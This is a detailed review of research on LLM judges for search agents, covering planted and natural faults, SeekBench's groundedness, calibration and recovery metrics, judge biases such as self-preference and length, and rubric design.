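Four of the six faults did not change the final reply. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so Δ was zero. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

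Detection rates quoted without the clean runs can therefore mislead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites Mohammadi's result as judges finding 45% of the defects in runs with a correct outcome. That figure is for the judge that saw only replies, and its Δ on those runs was just 0.048. In a more extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter model found 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

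The judge's instructions affect which faults it catches, as does the log it sees. In one of Mohammadi's planted faults, the agent looks up an order a second time when it should be reading the refund policy, a minor example of redundant search. The judge caught all 50 of these faults when told to check each step, but only six when it saw the same steps and was told to judge the reply. Anyone who wants a redundancy score should therefore ask the judge about redundancy explicitly rather than rely on a general question about quality.

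### Which parts of the log matter

Search agents fill their logs with retrieved text, and leaving it out would make judging much cheaper. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured what that would cost in a simulated hospital records system. She planted 416 faults in copies of 193 correct runs and gave six open-weight judges different amounts of the log. These are the results for faults that left the final answer unchanged, with the judge told to check each step:

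| What the judge saw | Δ | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| The records returned as well | 0.81 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 6% |

The retrieved records made a large difference, especially to false alarms. Adding the agent's own reasoning helped very little, and it did harm when the agent misreported a value from the records, lowering Δ by 0.18. The judge may have trusted the agent's account over the record. As a control, Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request. These had little effect on the verdicts, which makes it much more likely that her judges were responding to the faults.

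A judge with the full log might still have missed what the agent did in *GroundEval*. Ghafouri's judges flagged 95% of the runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, but that check is a known requirement before certain orders, and Mohammadi's judges had the procedure in their prompt. A judge of an open-ended search has no list of the pages the agent should open. It could tell from the log if the decisive page had appeared in the search results and the agent had ignored it. But if the page had never appeared, the log would look like a thorough search that found nothing.

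One remedy is to let the judge search for itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that use tools to look for missing evidence before they give a verdict, which a judge with a fixed prompt can't do. Such a judge could find the missing wiki page, but this means running a second search agent, whose searches might also fail.

### Unsupported claims

Mohammadi and Ghafouri both found that judges with the full log were still poor at noticing unsupported claims in an answer, the fault closest to poor groundedness. One of Mohammadi's faults adds an invented promise to the reply, such as a subscription cancellation that appears nowhere in the log. The judge that checked each step caught one of the four invented sentences in all eight runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

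A misreported value was the hardest fault for Ghafouri's judges, with a Δ of 0.45 when they saw the full log. She read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a run as safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Those judges had detected the fault but didn't count it as a failure, so clearer instructions about what counts as one might help more than a stronger model.

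Judges seem to assess groundedness better when they check claims one at a time than when they give the whole run one score. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, a judge decides whether the retrieved text supports each claim in a list. It agreed with human annotators on 91% of 67 claims from ten real runs. The sample is small, and the paper's summary of the check doesn't give the share of claims that had support. If that share was around 90%, a judge that approved everything would have done about as well.

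### Order, length and self-preference

Planted faults can also be used to measure a judge's biases, because the better answer is known in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers and showed a small Qwen model each original and its damaged version in both orders. In English, the judge favored the first position by only seven percentage points overall, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. A small average bias can therefore hide a lot of inconsistency. REFLECT also used both orders when its judges compared two versions directly.

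To test for length bias, KC padded answers with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures are rough because they come from only ten original answers per language. KC also designed a version of the test for agent runs, in which the worse run contains redundant steps, but reported results only for text. The agent version would be useful for testing judges of search agents, since a judge that treats extra steps as diligence would reward redundant searches.

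Length can also distort a test of planted faults. In REFLECT's sample of "incomplete coverage", the edited passage is less than half as long as the original. A judge that simply prefers longer text would get that pair right.

Two more papers measured self-preference on agents' work. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints. Relative to the other three, each judge was most generous to agents built on its own model family, and GPT-5 showed the smallest effect. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge on transcripts from task-oriented agents. The Claude judge scored Claude agents higher than the GPT judge did, and this gap was 0.75 points wider than the gap for other agents on a seven-point scale. Comparing two judges doesn't show which one is biased. The two still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation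 of 0.92, so the bias affected the scores more than the order.

Such gaps may not be evidence of leniency. Ghafouri's judges detected faults ten percentage points less often in runs by their own model family, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for the types of fault in those runs.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce judges' self-preference bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias, apparently because judges favor the kind of answer they would write. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew with output length on two benchmarks, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check. Agent runs are usually much longer than single answers, so the bias could be worse when judging them.

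Self-preference probably doesn't explain the Search-R2 result, since both agents used the same Qwen model and the judge was GPT-5.1. It's a more serious problem when one judge compares agents from different companies. Using judges from several model families and reporting their scores separately would at least make the bias visible.

*GAUGE* used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than any judge in REFLECT, but it measured bias rather than how well the judges detect faults. Mohammadi and Ghafouri planted faults more recently than REFLECT did, but they used smaller open-weight judges. REFLECT's percentages may therefore be too low for the best current models, and we can't tell from these later studies by how much.

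### Planted and natural faults

The main objection to all these tests is that real agents may not fail in the ways researchers choose. To address this, the REFLECT researchers compared their list of faults with real runs and found natural examples of many of them. In one, an agent kept trying to open the same inaccessible paper through different websites. But the benchmark contains similar numbers of most faults, while real agents make some mistakes far more often than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that most faults began as bad decisions or fabrications, often early in the run.

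Natural faults also affect the steps that follow. An agent that accepts a wrong birthplace in its second step will spend the rest of the run searching for rivers in the wrong town. In REFLECT, the steps after a planted fault still come from the run without the fault. This could make the fault easier to detect, because it is inconsistent with the later steps, or harder, because it causes no further errors.

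Mohammadi makes the most direct comparison between planted and real faults. He let a real model run his support desk 60 times, and his rule checker flagged 13 of those runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught six of the 13, whereas it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven runs it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the planted early stops never did. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success on planted faults can overstate how well a judge will do in practice.

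Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied faults that agents made on their own instead of planting them. They collected 2,790 runs from research agents and divided each into short segments, such as one round of searching or checking. Two language models proposed faulty segments, and human experts reviewed the proposals and added others. Relying on an unsupported claim counted as a fault, but a failed search or a tentative guess did not. Of the runs that succeeded, 36.9% contained at least one fault.

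They then asked judges to list the faulty segments in 1,000 of these runs. Four models given a plain prompt had F1 scores between 22% and 34%. F1 combines the share of flagged segments that were faulty with the share of faulty segments that the judge flagged. The models identified the first fault in only 10% to 16% of runs. These figures aren't comparable with REFLECT's accuracies, because finding every faulty segment is harder than scoring one version above another. But they show that judges don't struggle only with artificial faults.

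The same models scored between 48% and 55% when they followed a procedure for checking claims. They listed the claims the agent relied on, checked whether anything in the run supported each one, and traced where the agent later used the unsupported ones. General-purpose coding agents given the same runs did little better than the plain prompt, and sometimes worse, so the improvement probably came from checking claims and not just from doing more work.

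Natural faults have their own drawback because somebody has to find them. If both language models and the experts overlook a fault, the benchmark counts that segment as sound and penalises a judge that flags it. This problem doesn't arise for a fault that the researcher planted. Planted faults are best suited to comparing two prompts or two judges on the same pairs, because an unrealistic fault affects both sides. Estimating how many faults a judge will miss in real runs requires real runs that people have labelled.

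## Labelling each step by hand

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied real search runs with no planted faults. Three expert annotators labelled 190 runs, containing more than 1,800 steps, to create a dataset called SeekBench. The researchers then used a language model to apply the same labels to 28,493 runs, so they could compare agents trained by reinforcement learning with untrained ones. The labels the annotators settled on count as correct in SeekBench, so the results depend on how well the annotators agreed and what each label means.

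*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* later appeared at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, with a new subtitle. The new abstract describes SeekBench as an "evaluation framework" instead of a benchmark, but gives the same numbers of runs and steps. The detailed results below are from the 2025 version.

### The labels

Each turn in a SeekBench run except the last has a reasoning step, a search and the evidence the search returned. The last turn has a reasoning step and the answer.

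| Part of the run | What the labeller decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | What the step is for | Synthesis (drawing a conclusion from results), planning (deciding what to do next) or state assessment (working out what is missing) |
| Reasoning | Whether retrieved evidence supports it | Grounded or not grounded |
| Search | How the query relates to the one before | Initial, refined, follow-up or repeat |
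| Evidence | Whether it contains enough information | Sufficient or insufficient |
| Evidence | Whether it is unambiguous | Clear or unclear |

Evidence scores one point for being sufficient and one for being clear. The total gives the evidence state, which is poor at 0, partial at 1 and good at 2. Partial evidence can therefore be either a clear page that doesn't help at all or a page that contains the answer but is unclear because it mentions two people with the same name.

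The repeat label covers only the narrowest kind of search redundancy. The LLM judge sees only the current query and the previous one, and labels the current query a repeat if the two are the same. In the Orrin Library run, the judge might well label the second query a refinement of the first, although both returned the same page. The judge also couldn't detect that an agent had repeated a query from three turns earlier.

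### What the annotators agreed on

Agreement between the annotators was high, with an overall kappa of 0.811. They agreed most on what a step was for (above 0.8) and slightly less on its quality (above 0.75). Shao and colleagues also compared three LLM judges with the human labels, and kappa was 0.693 for GPT-4.1, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.754 for GPT-5. They used GPT-4.1-mini for the large sample.

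The researchers cut the number of fields to label from 12 to eight. When kappa for a field was below 0.5, they dropped the field if it was rare or ambiguous, or merged it with another if the two overlapped. This was sensible, because a score means little if labellers can't agree on it. But 0.811 therefore reflects only the qualities that labellers could agree on, and a search may have other important qualities that they couldn't agree on. Shao and colleagues don't list the fields they removed. They also seem to have refined the labels and measured agreement on the same 190 runs, so new annotators with new runs would probably agree somewhat less.

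Agreement can be much lower when the task requires more judgment. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), master's and doctoral students in computer science read failed agent runs and picked the step that caused the failure. Two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. To find the cause of a failure, annotators have to imagine how the run would have gone if the agent had acted differently, whereas SeekBench's annotators mostly had to compare a sentence with a passage.

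In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts label 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.767. They could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which could have raised agreement by steering both experts towards the same answer. But the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts weren't simply copying them.

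Two models can also agree closely with each other. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.82 between two models in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agents' runs. Comparing models with people, as Shao and colleagues did, is a better test because two models could share a misunderstanding.

### The reasoning quality index

Shao and colleagues measure groundedness with the reasoning quality index, or RQI. For one run,

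RQI = grounded reasoning steps / all reasoning steps.

An agent's index is the average over its runs, so a short run counts as much as a long one. Suppose the agent in the Orrin Library run wrote these five reasoning steps:

| Turn | Reasoning | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find out who designed the library. | Planning | Not grounded |
| 2 | I should check the architect's name. | Planning | Not grounded |
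| 3 | Ada Venn designed the library. | Synthesis | Grounded |
| 4 | I still don't know where Venn was born. | State assessment | Not grounded |
| 5 | Venn was born in Halmouth, and the Tarrow flows through Halmouth. | Synthesis | Not grounded |

The run scores 1/5, or 0.2. If the agent's only other run had two grounded steps out of four, the agent's index would be (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35.

Counting claims instead of steps gave the same run a groundedness of 2 out of 3. The step-level score is lower partly because one unsupported claim makes a whole step ungrounded, so the step with the Tarrow claim counts as ungrounded even though its claim about Halmouth is supported. It is also lower because three steps contain no claim about the world, and the LLM judge's instructions classify such steps as "Not Grounded".

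Those instructions also require the judge to find an exact or near-verbatim passage supporting each claim. Groundedness comes from attribution research, which allowed ordinary inference, such as working out George Harrison's age from two dates. A judge following SeekBench's instructions would mark that calculation as ungrounded, even if the agent had retrieved both dates.

An agent that reasons before its first search can't score 1 for groundedness, because it has no evidence yet and restating the question doesn't count as grounding. Runs in the large sample average about ten steps, or three to four turns. If every turn contains one reasoning step, even a perfect agent would score at most about 0.73 on runs of that length. The limit rises from 0.5 for a two-turn run to 0.8 for a five-turn run, so an agent that searches efficiently and finishes in fewer turns is at a disadvantage.

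### Did training make reasoning worse?

Shao and colleagues compared six agents on seven sets of questions. Two used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, one of them with a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). The other four (Search-R1, ReSearch, ASearcher and DeepResearcher) were trained by reinforcement learning.

The few-shot agent had the highest index, at 0.27, but answered less accurately than most trained agents. Its F1 score, which here gives partial credit for words shared with the gold answer, was 36.0, compared with 39.8 for ASearcher. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved answers without teaching agents to ground their reasoning.

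Scores varied widely by type of reasoning. Synthesis steps scored 0.56 for ASearcher and 0.63 for Search-R1, while planning steps scored below 0.2 for every agent. This helps explain why Search-R1's overall index was only 0.08 despite its high synthesis score. Even if every other step scored zero, synthesis steps can have made up at most about 13% of its reasoning. An agent may therefore have a low index because it rarely writes down its conclusions, even if those conclusions are well supported.

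The effect of training looks more moderate when agents with similar evidence are compared. With partial evidence, ASearcher, ReSearch and DeepResearcher grounded about half their steps, much like the untrained and few-shot agents. With good evidence, the untrained and few-shot agents rose to 0.64, while ASearcher reached 0.55, the other two stayed at around 0.5, and Search-R1 scored only 0.14. So the trained agents seem to make less use of good evidence in their written reasoning, but three of the four are much closer to the few-shot agent than Search-R1 is.

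The judge's mistakes matter most for the lowest scores. If GPT-4.1-mini wrongly marked one in 20 ungrounded steps as grounded, that would add almost 0.05 to an agent's index, more than half of Search-R1's total. Shao and colleagues report the judge's average agreement with people, but not its agreement on the grounding label alone, which the whole index depends on.

They also tested whether the synthesis scores predict answer quality. They gave each trained agent the reasoning and search results from another agent's run and asked it to write the answer without searching again. Search-R1, which had the highest synthesis score, improved F1 by 1.27 points on average, compared with 0.99 for ReSearch, 0.65 for DeepResearcher and 0.33 for ASearcher. These results give the synthesis score some support, though the differences are small and there are only four agents.

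From the same experiment, they suggest that the untrained model collects better evidence than its accuracy implies, because other agents improved on its answers more than on other models' answers. I don't think this follows, since the untrained model had the lowest F1 and therefore the most room for improvement.

 A fairer comparison is between final scores. Search-R1 reached an F1 of 37.0 with the untrained model's evidence and 39.3 with its own.

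### Plans without factual claims

One reason to count a bare plan as ungrounded is that plans should use what the agent has learned. In the Orrin Library run, the agent planned to check the architect's name even though a page had already given it. If plans were exempt, an agent could also avoid the measure by writing only plans.

But a plan that makes no claim has nothing for evidence to support. Labelling it "not grounded" puts a true and useful statement like "I still don't know where Venn was born" in the same category as an invented fact. It also makes the score depend on writing style. If the agent had written "Ada Venn designed the library, but I still don't know where Venn was born", a judge could mark the step as grounded, although the agent knew the same things and would run the same search. Planning steps by ASearcher and ReSearch scored above 0.5 when the evidence was good, while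 those by Search-R1 and DeepResearcher scored below 0.4. Some of that difference could come from how often each agent restates a fact before planning.

Fan and colleagues instead label steps neutral if they are reasonable but make little difference, including partial plans with no new insight and visits to pages that turn out to be unavailable. This avoids punishing exploration, but the labels measure progress rather than whether evidence supports the agent's claims. Inventing evidence and repeating a failed action both count as incorrect, so the labels alone can't separate poor groundedness from redundancy. The models the researchers tested as judges also struggled to tell neutral steps from incorrect ones.

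*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* splits a run into actions, claims and sub-queries, and separates faults of intent from faults of grounding. *AgentHallu* (2026) similarly distinguishes a subgoal that doesn't fit the task from a summary that misrepresents what the agent retrieved. Both can count a bad plan as a fault without calling it an unsupported claim.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies groundedness only to the answer, its citations and the retrieved documents. This removes the problem with plans, but it would miss an unsupported claim that misled the agent without appearing in the answer.

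The simplest fix for SeekBench would be to add a third label for steps that make no factual claim. The index would then cover only steps that make claims, and SeekBench would also report what share of all steps those are. The Orrin Library run, in which two of the five steps make claims, would score 1 out of 2. Someone could still score the plans on whether they were sensible given the evidence.

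### Good evidence and the decision to answer

Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without it. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence state measures something real. It probably does, but the gap doesn't show how much good evidence helps, because questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer.

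Their choice of questions probably widened the gap too, because it removed correct answers that had little evidence behind them. They dropped questions that agents could answer without searching, to reduce the role of parametric knowledge. They also dropped questions for which an agent got credit for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and explained why. One was "Who developed the CPU?", with the answer "John von Neumann".

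The evidence state also feeds into the calibration error, which measures whether an agent answers at the right time. The ideal agent answers if the evidence state is 2 and keeps going otherwise. For one run,

CE = Σ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − ideal(k)|,

where the sum covers the three evidence states k, and ideal(k) is 1 for good evidence and 0 for the other two. This works out as the share of turns on which the agent made the wrong choice. An agent that answers on its fourth turn without ever finding good evidence has an error of 1/4. If it had searched unsuccessfully for nine turns and answered on the tenth, its error would be 1/10, although its answer would be just as poorly supported.

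Shao and colleagues also report how often agents answered without finding good evidence, which they call overconfidence, and how often agents found it but never answered, which they call overcautiousness.

| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
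| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| All trained agents | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training cut overconfident answers by almost half but barely reduced the calibration error. Few-shot prompting alone achieved more than half of that small reduction in calibration error. The rise in overcautiousness came mostly from Search-R1, while the other three trained agents were only slightly more cautious than the untrained model.

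An agent that finds good evidence more often will have fewer overconfident runs, even if it decides when to stop in the same way. So the fall in overconfidence doesn't necessarily mean that trained agents became better at deciding when to answer. To check, we would need to compare how often each agent answered in runs that never reached good evidence.

A more serious problem is that the evidence state doesn't show whether the agent could answer the original question. The LLM judge is given the search query and the results, but not that question. In the Orrin Library run, the first search is for the architect and returns a page that names one, so the evidence counts as clear and sufficient. Under the ideal policy, the agent should then answer immediately, before it knows where Venn was born.

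The second and fourth searches also return good evidence for their own queries. If the last turn keeps the evidence state from the fourth search, the measure counts the agent as wrong on three of five turns, for an error of 0.6. On all three, the agent decided to continue, and it did need more information. Its real mistake was to answer without looking up the river, which the measure counts as correct. Four of the seven question sets consist of questions that need several facts, so this could affect many of the results. It may also help explain why agents were right less than a third of the time with "good" evidence.

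*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (2026) tracks this better with an "Epistemic Ledger", which records at each step whether the search results support each requirement of the question and whether the agent believes that requirement is met. For the Orrin Library question, the ledger would have entries for the architect, the birthplace and the river, and would show at the end that the agent had treated the river as settled without any support. This takes more labelling than one score per search, but it shows which requirements still lack support.

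Even a careful labeller can misjudge whether evidence is sufficient. Shao and colleagues describe a ReSearch agent that had to answer "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" It found a page saying that Jack Dee won *Celebrity Big Brother 1* in March 2001, but kept searching to clarify which series the question meant. It eventually answered "Jack Dee", which Shao and colleagues present as a correct answer reached through unnecessary searches. But *Celebrity Big Brother* didn't move to Channel 5 until 2011, and Paddy Doherty won that series, so the answer appears to be wrong and the agent was right to keep checking.

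### Recovering from poor results

The evidence recovery function measures how quickly agents find good evidence:

ERF(t) = runs that have recovered by turn t / all runs.

If four runs in ten have recovered by the first turn and three more by the third, ERF(1) is 0.4 and ERF(3) is 0.7. A run that finds good evidence with its first search counts as recovered, although it had nothing to recover from. The function therefore measures the quality of an agent's first query as well as its ability to adapt.

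Shao and colleagues also count a run as recovered if the agent answers correctly, even if it never found good evidence. An agent that gives up after three useless searches and guesses correctly has recovered by this definition. Their formula is broader than their description because its term for correctness applies to the whole run, not a particular turn. Taken literally, the formula counts every run with a correct final answer as recovered on turn 1.

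This weakens Shao and colleagues' conclusion that designers should prioritise adaptive searching. ASearcher had the highest F1 and the best recovery, while DeepResearcher had the lowest F1 of the trained agents and the worst recovery. But if correct answers count as recovery, more accurate agents will tend to recover more often however they search. They caption the curves as showing only the move to good evidence, which would avoid the problem, but they define recovery differently. Recovery should depend on evidence alone, with accuracy reported separately.

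The comparison of search types is more useful because it tracks the evidence that follows each kind of query. It uses Kaplan–Meier analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. Here, "survival" means still lacking good evidence, and a run that ends early is like a patient who leaves. Refined and follow-up queries led to good evidence fastest, while repeated queries helped very little.

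Part of that result is almost guaranteed, since the same query to the same search engine usually returns the same pages. Agents may also repeat queries more often on hard questions, where any query is less likely to succeed. The method also assumes that runs that end early would otherwise have gone much like those that continue, which is doubtful when an agent stops because it has given up or settled on an answer. A stronger test would take runs stuck at the same point, give some a repeated query and others a refined one, and compare the results.

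## How rubrics define and separate the qualities

SeekBench's groundedness scores were low partly because its rules count a plan with no factual claims as "not grounded". Scores from LLM judges depend just as heavily on how the rubric defines each quality, and two rubrics can use the same name for different qualities.

### Rival definitions

Papers define information density differently. He et al. define it as the usefulness of what the agent retrieved relative to everything its searches returned. In the prompt that *Time to REFLECT* uses for whole runs, it means whether the run contains "specific facts, numbers, and concrete details", whether or not those details helped.

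Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, use neither definition. They studied search agents that read their own history as an image, which takes fewer tokens than text. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each run from 0 to 2 on five qualities: evidence uptake, entity tracking (keeping people and relationships straight), query progression, stopping and answer grounding. *IdeaTrail* (2026) provides a fourth rubric, for agents that develop research ideas.

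| Rubric | Support for claims | Useful searching | Repeated or unneeded searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Retrieved information supports key claims and intermediate conclusions | Most of what the agent retrieves helps to solve the task | The agent avoids repeated or unnecessary queries |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Claims are accurate and consistent with the evidence | The run contains specific facts and numbers | No separate score |
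| Fan, Zhou and colleagues | Evidence fully supports the answer; the agent uses key facts correctly | Each query targets the precise missing fact | Redundant queries lower the query score; needless searches lower the stopping score |
| *IdeaTrail* | No hallucinations or unsupported paper titles, as part of "safety" | The agent reads the important papers closely | No separate score |

These rubrics would give very different scores to one of the runs in *Reading Is Not Reasoning*. The agent had to say when the father of Otto II, Prince of Anhalt-Aschersleben, died. Its first search returned the answer: Otto II was the son of Otto I, who died on 25 June 1304. The agent then searched for Otto I and his father, Henry II, and answered 1266, the year Henry II died.

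A judge using REFLECT's definition could rate this run's density highly, because the run is full of names and dates. The score should be lower under He and colleagues' definition, since the agent needed only the first of its three searches. The judge in *Reading Is Not Reasoning* gave the run 0 out of 10. By contrast, if an agent checks whether a bridge is open, finds a one-line closure notice and answers "no", its run could score low under REFLECT's definition, because it contains hardly any facts or numbers, but high under He and colleagues', because everything the agent retrieved was useful.

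Under REFLECT's definition, a fault can raise the density score. The invented tax study included a specific percentage, so it could raise the density score while lowering the factual alignment score. REFLECT averages its scores, so a one-point rise and a one-point fall would cancel out, and the judge would miss the fault. This may be one reason judges did so badly on invented evidence.

Other problems come from combining different questions in one score. REFLECT's "factual alignment" covers both accuracy and consistency with the evidence, so a judge has no clear way to score a false claim that a retrieved page supports. *IdeaTrail*'s "safety" score covers leakage, hallucination, fake web addresses and unsupported paper titles, and a low score doesn't show which occurred. *IdeaTrail* does report a separate grounding rate for the files the agent produces. Fan, Zhou and colleagues' judge had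 to label every search either useful or redundant. In the Orrin Library run, it would have to call the search that found the awards page redundant, although that search repeated nothing.

### Whether separate scores measure separate things

Defining qualities well is of little use if the judge scores them all alike. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, completeness, clarity, how well it justified the answer, and overall quality. The scores all correlated at 0.9 or above, where 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly together, so the researchers used only the overall score.

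The judge seems to be repeating one judgement under five labels, but a few very bad traces could produce the same result. The average overall score was about 89. Suppose 90% of traces score around 95 on two qualities and 10% score around 45, and that within each group the two scores vary independently by about 4 points. The correlation across all traces would still be 0.93. The overall correlation would therefore be about the same whether or not the judge separated the qualities among good traces.

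The set-up also differed from search because the traces answered multiple-choice questions and had no queries or retrieved pages to score. The prompt gave the correct answer and instructed GPT-5 to ignore whether the model had chosen it. GPT-5 could still see when the reasoning was leading to a wrong answer, which may have lowered every score. Groundedness and redundancy concern different parts of a search run, so they should be easier to separate than coherence and clarity.

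In *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues compared a search agent that read its history as text with two that read it as images, AgentOCR and CAPS. They trained CAPS to imitate the text agent. The judge scored runs on 2,795 questions without knowing which agent produced each run. The table also includes a computed measure of repeated queries and counts of two error labels assigned by the same judge.

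| Measure | AgentOCR | CAPS | Text history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query progression (0–2) | 1.131 | 1.207 | 1.232 |
| Rate of near-repeats of earlier queries (× 100) | 9.80 | 3.94 | 7.39 |
| Stopping (0–2) | 1.008 | 1.062 | 1.075 |
| "Premature answer" labels | 946 | 823 | 645 |
| "Redundant confirmation" labels | 433 | 560 | 832 |
| Answer grounding (0–2) | 1.080 | 1.186 | 1.259 |

The scores for the five qualities probably reflect more than the judge's general impression of each agent. A general impression could explain why the text agent came first and AgentOCR last on all five, but the gap between them was 0.22 points for evidence uptake and only 0.07 for stopping.

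Some scores obscure differences between the agents. CAPS repeated itself about half as often as the text agent but scored slightly lower on query progression. The judge may still be right, because a new query can miss the precise fact the agent needs. The text agent had the best stopping score despite having by far the most redundant confirmations, probably because it answered too early less often. The stopping score penalises both faults, so a developer can't tell from it whether an agent searches too much or too little.

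### Testing for a halo effect

The Otto II run's total of 0 means it scored 0 for query progression, the rubric's score for redundant or irrelevant queries. The first query found the answer, so a score of 1, for some information gain, seems fairer. The judge may have marked the queries down because the final answer was wrong, which would be a halo effect, or it may have given more weight to the two later searches.

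Researchers can test whether a judge lets one quality affect its score for another by changing one quality of a run and checking whether the scores for unrelated qualities change. For example, they could duplicate a search and its results in a good run. The non-redundancy score should fall, and so should information density if it means the share of useful searches. Groundedness should stay the same, because every claim has the same support as before. If it falls, the judge is letting redundancy affect its groundedness score.

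Because some definitions overlap, the researchers should write down which scores they expect to change before they run the test. REFLECT's annotators saw a list of the scores expected to drop for each planted fault. Its main accuracy figures use only the average score, but the same pairs could be used to check whether the expected scores fell.

Another test is to replace only the final answer with a wrong one. The score for answer grounding should fall, but the scores for the earlier queries shouldn't. Researchers could also score each quality in a separate call and see whether the correlations weaken. That result is harder to interpret, because separate calls add random variation, which lowers correlations even if the judge is no better at distinguishing the qualities. Researchers would therefore need to compare the scores with human labels, or with something a program can count, such as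 repeated queries.

### Rubrics for particular questions

The rubrics described so far use the same wording for every question. REFLECT suggests writing a separate rubric for each instance, because fixed rubrics helped its judges assess reports but had mixed effects when they assessed runs.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) builds its rubrics from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The plaintiff's claim and the court's order are at the top, and the issues the court had to settle are below, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. In an insurance case, for example, the issue of whether a death was an accident splits into whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. The judge model checks whether the reasoning raises each issue and whether it reaches the court's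 conclusion.

Two groups of lawyers used these rubrics to score answers to 44 cases. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but penalizes small score differences less than large ones. GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and a small Gemma model at 0.20. The model that Lee and colleagues examined in detail was too generous, often accepting a legal concept similar but not equivalent to the right one.

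Lee and colleagues also had the judges give each answer a single score from 0 to 10. The judges agreed less on these scores, even though they could consult the full court judgment. The advantage of the issue rubrics therefore probably comes from asking many small questions rather than from giving the judge more information. Part of it may also come from the scoring, since half the points depend on whether the final order is correct, a simple yes-or-no question. Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out that they share the same leniency.

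Search questions rarely come with anything as detailed as a court judgment, but a judge could use a short list of required facts in a similar way. For the Orrin Library question, the list would contain the architect, the birthplace and the river, and the judge could check whether the agent found support for each. The judge couldn't use this list to identify repeated queries, so redundancy still needs a general definition.

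### Rubrics built from past failures

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) built rubrics from mistakes that models had made. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet what had gone wrong in failed reasoning traces, giving it summaries of the traces and, where available, correct solutions. This produced 234 to 296 error descriptions for each of three fields. To score a new trace, the judge picks relevant keywords, checks the errors filed under them and marks the trace wrong if any apply.

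The counts below follow from the rates they report on traces they had not used to build the rubrics.

| Field | Wrong traces caught, plain prompt | With rubric | Correct traces accepted, plain prompt | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 of 41 | 26 of 41 | 32 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Maths | 5 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 85 of 93 | 52 of 93 |
| Chemical engineering | 80 of 103 | 85 of 103 | 32 of 55 | 33 of 55 |

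The rubrics made the judge much better at catching wrong traces in coding and maths, but also made it reject many more correct ones. In maths, where most traces were correct, the share of right verdicts fell from 73% to 57%. With hundreds of possible errors to check, a judge is likely to find one that seems to apply, even in a correct trace. Tests of a long rubric therefore need to include plenty of correct traces.

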